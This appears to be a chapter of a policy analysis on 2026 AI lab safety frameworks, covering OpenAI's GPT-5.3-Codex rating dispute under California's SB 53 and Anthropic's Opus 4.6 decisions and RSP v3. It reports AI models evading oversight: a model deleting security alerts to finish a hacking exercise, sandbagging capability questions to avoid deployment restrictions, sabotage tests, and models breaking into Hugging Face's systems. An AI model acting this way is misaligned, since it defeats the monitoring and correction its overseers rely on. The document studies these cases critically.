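On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model for long jobs that combine programming with research and the use of other software. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's model as part of an effort to win back the lead in AI coding, and reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaching its own Preparedness Framework with the release. If the group was right, OpenAI also broke SB 53, the California law that requires large labs to follow the frameworks they publish.

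The accusation arose from OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had treated that way, and the framework includes extra requirements for that level.

### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI used the same three kinds of hacking test it had used for its autumn models. For the capture-the-flag exercises, it gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools and kept only professional-level challenges. On CVE-Bench, the model had to attack web applications from outside, without their source code or any hint about the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble setting up the rest. On Cyber Range, the model received only a general goal and had to plan the attack itself.

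| Test | Attempts | Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 16 per challenge | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 3 per challenge | Average success of a single attempt | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 16 per network | Share of 15 networks with at least one success | 53% | 80% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High because it didn't operate consistently enough. On CVE-Bench, the company's test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored three percentage points higher, or about three more successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI gives no passing scores in the system card, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the older model missed High.

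The improvement on Cyber Range was larger, but it depended partly on which networks were tested. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 10 of the 11 older networks, compared with 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November. It also solved two of the four networks that OpenAI had just added, while the earlier Codex models solved none. In one of these, it worked out by itself that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used what it learned to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

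In another exercise, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability and recorded the exercise as a failure for the model, because its later attempts at similar tricks didn't work.

The outside results were weaker. In Irregular's network attack tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex but below the 100% scored by the ordinary GPT-5.2. The new model solved none of the more realistic multi-stage scenarios.

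OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence either way. The model's excellent scores on OpenAI's own tests did not oblige the company to give that rating, and it could have cited Irregular's results to keep the model below High. The rating had a commercial cost, since it meant more monitoring and more restrictions on customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, otherwise critical of the release, praised the decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

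### The safeguards against misuse

OpenAI combined several measures to keep attackers from using the model:

- It trained the model to help with ordinary security work but to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or writing malware.
- A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI judged how dangerous they were.
- OpenAI kept a record of risky behaviour for each account, sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model, and could suspend or ban users.
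- People who often used the advanced hacking abilities had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI also held back full access for businesses that wanted to build the model into their own software, which would have let them automate its use at scale, Fortune (2026) reported on launch day. Paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately. Four days later, Altman announced that it was rolling out to the popular programming tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code.

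These safeguards had clear weaknesses, most of which OpenAI disclosed. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second AI caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on every test request. The British government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to write a single message that got forbidden help on 78% of a set of requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI judged that it didn't need to delay the launch over the six jailbreaks, because an attacker who got past one safeguard would still face the others.

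The hired attackers had also tested the new monitor on earlier models, not on GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI thought the difference was unlikely to matter much. OpenAI did write a Safeguards Report on misuse, and the Safety Advisory Group accepted it. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger, that the model itself might take harmful actions while OpenAI's staff were using it.

### What the framework says about misalignment

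Table 1 of the framework lists each threshold's ability, the risk it creates and the safeguards required. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must secure it against theft, protect against misuse when deploying it externally, contribute to better cyberdefence, and have misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment". The entry on misalignment safeguards doesn't mention autonomy.

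In the column for risks, OpenAI describes two. One is that attackers could carry out far more attacks than they can now. The other, which arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, is that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could leave the company unable to track any other danger.

Table 2 covers research categories, which are abilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure or that could weaken its other safeguards. One of them is long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the three main areas.

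Table 3 lists five claims that OpenAI could make in such a report:

- The model isn't capable of carrying out tasks autonomously.
- It consistently applies human values.
- It reliably follows instructions.
- Human and AI oversight would detect and stop harmful actions.
- The computer system around the model gives it no means of causing harm.

A single claim can be enough, provided it deals with every plausible route to severe harm.

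These rules cover internal use, so they would have applied even if OpenAI had never sold the model. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI's use fits the term. Its staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, according to a company post that Mowshowitz quotes. In the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI didn't argue that its internal use was small. Any breach would have begun when large numbers of staff started using the model, possibly before 5 February, and delaying the public launch would not have fixed it.

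OpenAI did have some protection, because it had begun monitoring its internal models about five months earlier. The system covered all staff use of Codex through the company's standard software. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions afterwards and couldn't stop them. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, so it could not argue that it had met the requirement anyway.

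### The accusation and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI raised the problem itself in a note near the end of the card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could lead readers to think that every model at High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in a future version of the framework.

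The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had triggered the requirement by rating the model High, then released it without the safeguards. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a lab can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

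An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was sure it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws. The spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that finding.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity, writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me." He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and was now blaming the wording. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed with Calvin, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case. Gallagher also notes that no independent body exists to settle such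 a dispute before a lab releases its model.

### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's interpretation has some support. The safeguards column in Table 1 is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each entry should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in that column that involves a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy. Under Section 4.1, staff are likewise supposed to start from the plausible ways harm could happen and choose safeguards for those. If a model can't act alone for long, there may be no plausible route to that harm for safeguards to block.

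Table 2 is unclear. Its entry describes a response to long-range autonomy, which suggests that the response is needed only when a model has that ability. Read literally, the table would also have required a misalignment report for every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI may have been neglecting the rule for months, or it may never have intended the rule to apply so broadly.

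The rest of the text favours the Midas Project. The entry in Table 1 already contains one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. Table 3 creates a more serious problem for OpenAI. The first claim it lists for a misalignment report is that the model lacks autonomy, and an appendix says this claim would be supported by evaluations of long-range autonomy showing that the model can't act as the threat model describes. If OpenAI needed a report only for models with long-range autonomy, no required report could truthfully make that claim. The framework therefore seems to require OpenAI to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report, rather than use it as a reason not to write one.

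The stricter reading is also more practical because it bases the rule on the cybersecurity rating and the scale of internal use, both of which OpenAI knows. The other reading would apply the rule only once a model was capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI couldn't yet measure. The company had made long-range autonomy a research category because it was still developing the threat model and the tests.

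OpenAI may well be right about what it meant in April 2025, but its interpretation is hard to find in the framework's text. The framework also provides no clear way to settle the question in a system card. It gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but has no similar provision for when the required safeguards are unclear. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the launch and published its reasons up to 30 days later. Critics would have objected to the weaker rule, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger defense against the accusation that it violated its framework.

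The claim of ambiguity might also help OpenAI less in court than in public. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, especially since the company disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring in the same card. But the exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A judge could still find the text unclear and accept OpenAI's reading.

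What OpenAI owed depends on the model as well as on the text:

| | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Every High model in large-scale internal use needs misalignment safeguards | OpenAI owed a report, which could have relied on the lack of autonomy | OpenAI owed a report and other working safeguards |
| Only High models with long-range autonomy need them | OpenAI owed nothing more | OpenAI owed a report and other working safeguards |

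The two interpretations lead to different results only if the model lacked autonomy, in which case they differ on whether OpenAI had to produce a report. OpenAI skipped a check that its framework required if the Midas Project's interpretation is correct, but under its own interpretation it complied, provided it was right that the model lacked autonomy. The evidence best supports the view that OpenAI reinterpreted a rule on the day it released a model that the rule, as written, appeared to cover. How much that matters for safety depends on how well OpenAI could measure autonomy.

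### What the proxy evaluations could show

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when a plan requires it. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. The only proxy it named was TerminalBench, a public test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and ahead of 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Altman included the result in his launch announcement, so OpenAI was advertising the model with a score from the same test it cited as evidence of the model's limits. Both uses can be valid, because a model can be good at short tasks and bad at long ones. But OpenAI didn't say what score it would have considered worrying.

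Such a test can show only a little about whether a model can sustain a long operation, as a simplified example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each task on a short test has five steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It would complete 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the tasks, but only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of attacks with 50 steps. A score of 77% is therefore consistent with OpenAI's view that the model couldn't sustain a long operation.

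But a misaligned model running in thousands of sessions inside a lab could try many times. With an 8% chance each time, it would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Small gains in reliability also matter more on long tasks. If the model got each step right 99% of the time, its score on the short test would rise from 77% to 95%, while its success rate on the 50-step attack would rise from 8% to about 61%. A low score on short tasks would be fairly good evidence that a model can't complete long ones, but a high score wouldn't establish whether it can.

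Other evidence supported OpenAI. The model's failure on all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios suggests that it couldn't yet run a realistic attack alone. OpenAI wrote in its March system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it had seen "limited coherence and goal sustenance" in GPT-5.3-Codex while monitoring its internal use. Observations of months of real work are better evidence than a public benchmark. But OpenAI published these observations only after the dispute had begun, and it gave no figures or examples.

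It also fits awkwardly with the February card, where OpenAI justified the High rating partly by the model's "coherent progress through multi-step operations" and said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model could have improved without crossing the threshold, but OpenAI hadn't said where the threshold was. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model and found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

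Apollo Research's findings give another reason for caution. Apollo found low rates of deception overall, but the model sometimes deliberately did worse on questions about its abilities, in some cases after reasoning that this would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. When Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI system, it scored an average of 0.88 out of 1 (taking the best of ten attempts), compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. These were short tasks in a simple setting, and Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide its sabotage under realistic monitoring. Still, Apollo noted that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model is unable to do, and OpenAI's defence was an argument of that type.

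OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Mowshowitz argued that the first standard should apply to both. His position goes a little beyond the framework, which has no High threshold for autonomy and doesn't require OpenAI to assume the worst about every ability it can't measure. But if OpenAI doesn't have a reliable test, failing to find autonomy is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

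### The attorney general and the July restatement

A representative of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no public decision on the February complaint is known.

In August the state opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over a different matter, the July incident in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In late September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies complied with California law. By then the Midas Project had made a separate SB 53 allegation, about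 missing risk assessments for the Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

Bonta's lawsuit followed in November. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reported that the suit accuses OpenAI of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigations. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This allegation resembles the Midas Project's complaint but concerns the testing of experimental models in the summer, so the suit offers little guidance on who was right in February.

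Johnston returned to his complaint in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. He said that OpenAI had excused itself in February because its model lacked long-range autonomy, but that the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

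The July incident removes the defence that OpenAI used in February. The models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, reportedly worked independently for days. Even on OpenAI's own interpretation, then, they had both High capability in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy, so the framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had been capable of the same thing, because OpenAI had improved its models for five months in between.

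The break-in also gives a policy reason to favor the stricter reading. Table 1 describes the risk that a model gets past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which is roughly what happened. If OpenAI had built the safeguards in February, for a model that may not have needed them, it would have had several months to improve them before testing a model that did need them.

### How far competition explains the decision

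The timing of this launch suggests competition more strongly than most do, because two labs released competing coding models on the same day. If three rivals each released a model every six weeks on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one would launch on any given day would be only about 7%. One lab may well have chosen its date with the other in mind, but no public evidence shows which lab did so, or that OpenAI shortened a test as a result. OpenAI's testers had been attacking the new monitor since December.

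The card contains a few errors that suggest OpenAI finished it in a hurry, though they are weak evidence about the safeguards. A passage on protecting model weights still refers to ChatGPT agent, a product from the previous July. In the text, OpenAI names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the only earlier model to have solved one of the simulated networks, but the results table lists GPT-5.2-Codex instead.

Gallagher argues generally that any company that slows down loses ground to competitors that don't, so it feels pressure to weaken its commitments. She cites no one at OpenAI who gave this pressure as the reason for the company's interpretation. OpenAI's conduct also doesn't fit a simple account of a company racing its competitors. It gave the model a rating it could have avoided, held back full business access, and restricted its coding tool more than Anthropic restricted Claude Code, as Mowshowitz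 noted with some surprise.

The competitive pressure probably came more from OpenAI's internal use of the model than from the launch date. Altman wrote that it had been "amazing to watch how much faster" OpenAI could finish GPT-5.3-Codex by using the model itself. The misuse safeguards inconvenienced some customers but did not stop OpenAI's engineers from using the model to build its successor. To comply with the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to restrict its engineers' use until it had better monitoring, or find convincing evidence that the model couldn't act alone. Restricting their use would have slowed work on the next model while Anthropic's engineers continued to use their own.

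SB 53 gave OpenAI little reason to delay the release. Mowshowitz wrote that if a fine in the millions were the only concern, he wouldn't have delayed the model by even a day to avoid it. He also thought enforcing the law in this case would be awkward, because the state would be punishing OpenAI for making a comparatively good commitment and for being honest about not having met it.

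## February to March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause

On 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI first treated a coding model as High in cybersecurity, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reported that the model scored too high on all of the company's hacking tests for them to measure further progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so it required no extra safeguards in response, although Anthropic said it was investing in harder tests and closer monitoring.

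The policy did have thresholds for AI research and biological weapons. Opus 4.6 had also saturated most of the automated tests in those areas, so Anthropic had to decide by other means whether the model had crossed the thresholds.

### Ruling out a threshold without a test

To cross the next threshold for AI research, a model had to be able to take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic checked for this ability with rule-out tests, which cover skills that any such researcher would need. A model that fails them is below the threshold, but a model that passes could be on either side of it. These are some of the results:

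| Task | Level Anthropic had set | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a piece of low-level code run faster | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental supporting software |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Research tasks based on Anthropic's own work | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex checks | 66% |
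| Fix difficult software bugs | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 |

Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code in the first task 300 times faster. The experimental software more than doubled the model's result, so better tools might bring out abilities that the standard tests had missed. The model fell just short on the software bugs, which belong to an easier threshold whose requirements Anthropic had already met. Evidently, a model doesn't have to pass every easier test before it passes a harder one.

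Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months, better software and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as none out of 16.

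Anthropic had a reason to ask again, because several of the five who said yes had given other answers inconsistent with that. Some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers counted against ruling out the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a follow-up leads one person in five to change their answer, whichever answer they gave. Contacting all 16 would turn one of the five yeses into a no and about two of the noes into yeses, leaving six yeses. Contacting only the five who said yes would leave four.

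Anthropic's February Risk Report relied on the same survey, and the company asked METR to review that part of it. METR noted in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The survey's title referred to the level 4 decision, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards low estimates. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

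METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed. So the evidence that persuaded METR arrived after the launch, when Anthropic could no longer have used it to decide whether to release the model. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.)

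### When judgement can replace a test

When a lab's tests no longer distinguish models that have an ability from models that lack it, the lab can reasonably rely on the judgement of people who have seen the model do real work. Anthropic's staff had seen Opus 4.6 do such work, and they reported that it lacked taste in choosing simple solutions, struggled to change its plans when it learned something new and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic also reviewed its engineers' use of the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that it had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failed tasks are better evidence than the survey because a sceptical colleague can examine them.

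A test with a preset passing score also keeps the same standard as the launch date approaches, which a survey can easily fail to do. Anthropic didn't decide in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold, writing only that it would expect "many" from a model that had crossed it. Without a number, five yes answers out of 16 that would look like a warning in a quiet month can look like a misunderstanding in the week of a launch.

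A deadline can bias such a decision even if nobody is dishonest. The launch goes ahead if the reviewers conclude that the model is below the threshold, but asking for another month to be sure holds up their colleagues and lets a rival go first, so reviewers who are unsure will tend to settle on "below". A short schedule also limits how many people a lab can ask and how long they have used the model. A lab can reduce the bias by fixing the number beforehand, following up with everyone or no one, and deciding in advance what it will do if the answer remains unclear.

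*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a model passes every test for a property, the lab should either presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. Rule-out tests can't support that presumption, because a model can pass them without being able to do the whole job. The criticism of the tests is fair, since Anthropic had already warned with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, that it was finding the thresholds harder to rule out. Mowshowitz, in a post also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its level 3 safeguards, but that its system for deciding this had broken down, though he considered every other lab's system worse.

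Version 2.2 of the policy, in force on the day Opus 4.6 launched, required Anthropic to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic wrote that it was in a "gray zone" with Opus 4.6 and that "the margin to the threshold is unclear". It's hard to see how Anthropic could show that the model was sufficiently far from a threshold without knowing the distance.

This had limited practical effect for AI research, because a model over the threshold would have needed level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written report on how Anthropic had reduced the risks from a misaligned model. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a disputed judgement. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the model's release. OpenAI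 wrote no misalignment report for GPT-5.3-Codex that week, saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

A mistake about biological weapons would have been more serious, because Anthropic expected a model over the next threshold to need level 4 safeguards, which it had never fully defined. But Anthropic had better evidence about this risk than a survey. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to help write laboratory instructions for a difficult virology task. Their instructions averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8.

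In earlier rounds, Anthropic set that level at 4.5. It lowered the figure after consulting experts, because it thought the stricter one better reflected the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. The change made it easier to rule out the threshold. It didn't affect this result, since 6.6 is above both figures, but it could affect a later one. Anthropic acknowledged that the result for Opus 4.6 was less clear than it would like, and it expected the threshold to be harder to rule out for the next models.

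### Using the model to repair its own tests

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that a misaligned model could use such access to influence measurements of its own abilities, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand while development schedules remain tight.

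This is one of the few cases in which a lab has said in its own safety report that haste affected its testing. Anthropic didn't have to disclose this, so the statement is stronger evidence than a critic's suspicion would be. But the company didn't say what had shortened the schedule or name any competitor.

Anthropic judged the danger to be small because it had found no sign that Opus 4.6 had coherent harmful goals. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, calls this circular, since Anthropic looked for the problem with a tool that might be causing it, and objects that the company offered no concrete remedy. The charge of circularity is only partly right, because outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model's behaviour. However, Anthropic's reassurance addresses deliberate sabotage, and an ordinary mistake is more likely. If the model makes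 a mistake while repairing a program that grades answers, the program could record success at a dangerous task as a failure.

AI help can also improve testing. Anthropic had Claude compare results across its tests of AI research ability, and the comparison revealed grading failures and two parts of the code-speed task in which Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions. Staff had found the same behaviour in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts. A lab short of time could keep most of this benefit by having a person or a different model approve every change to the test software.

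### What replaced the promise to pause

On 24 February, 19 days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made these decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, says the company's risk assessment had felt subject to "distortive pressures". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, say Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because it might then have to build very expensive safeguards or stop.

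In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures for their level. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes this promise and reviews its history. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this into the clause about rivals with weaker safeguards, which also required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

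Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the models | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to stop |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Expected at level 4 | Recommended for the whole industry |
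| Next threshold for AI research | Can replace an entry-level researcher | Can fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic owes at that threshold | A case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work on a list of safety projects, with published reports on their progress |

Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that meets the new threshold for AI research, in two situations:

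- Anthropic is clearly ahead, with no competitor close to building such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if three labs are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. This case is closer to the coding market of early 2026 than either situation Anthropic listed.

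Anthropic replaced the general promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other labs create anyway. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

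Risk Reports give outsiders more information about internal models than before, but Anthropic doesn't have to finish one before a launch, so several models could appear between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, the company must publicly discuss what has changed, for example in the system card.

It had been unclear whether Opus 4.6 crossed the AI research threshold, and the rewrite replaced that threshold with the measure Anthropic had previously used for a higher level. The change looks convenient, because Anthropic had just written that models in the near future could cross the old threshold "with high probability". However, Anthropic also added a category for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work, which covers much of the same danger and begins at a lower level of ability. For that category, it said it expected to keep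 meeting the standard it recommends to others.

The change may have had little effect on Anthropic's legal duties, because the company complies with laws such as SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A lab that keeps two documents can make its more ambitious promises in the one the state is less likely to enforce. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions.

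### Can one lab's pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without them, it said, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the lab that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

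Anthropic also said in its announcement that test results had been too ambiguous to convince others that its models were dangerous. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Slower studies ended after stronger models had come out. Anthropic added that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research institute RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

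Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would, within two years, have abilities that called for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic's argument depends on how other labs would respond if it paused. Suppose a careful lab would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster with the first extremely powerful model, and a careless lab a 30% chance. If each is equally likely to get there first, the overall risk is 20%. If the careful lab pauses, the careless one gets there first and the risk rises to 30%, as Anthropic fears. But the careless lab may have been taking less care because it had a rival close behind. If the pause leads it to take more care and its risk falls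 to 15%, the overall risk is lower than if both labs had continued. Anthropic offered no estimate of how its own presence affects the other labs, though the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that an extra competitor generally makes everyone less careful.

A pause might also change what governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that could have prompted collective action. Karnofsky expected a pause based on ambiguous evidence to look like a false alarm. No leading lab had tried pausing, so neither prediction had been tested.

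Critics objected most strongly to how Anthropic had treated its promise to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had earlier rebuked a sceptic by saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now replied that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, and that he had never claimed Anthropic wouldn't change it. Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

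The objection to the new promises is that they depend on rivals and so may restrain nobody. Suppose three labs each promise to add a burdensome safeguard once the other two have it. If none has it at the start, all three can keep their promises forever without doing anything. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others didn't follow. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. This matters because some lab has to strengthen its safeguards first. A regulator or a trusted auditor could solve this by having all the labs act together. Anthropic recommends outside oversight of that kind but can't provide it alone. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is narrower because it applies only after a rival acts, whereas Anthropic withdrew its general promise before any rival had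 forced the choice.

Some critics still preferred the new text. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise to pause that they had always doubted Anthropic would keep. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

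Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead in nearly every case, but promised to admit he was wrong if it ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

Of the rule changes up to this point, the end of the pause promise has the clearest link to competition, because Anthropic itself cited competition as a reason. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

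Blaming rivals also makes a company that has broken a promise look better, so these statements deserve some skepticism. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design, and wrote that he didn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. But in the policy itself, Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". Neither account links the date of the change to a particular launch.

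### GPT-5.4 Pro and the missing card

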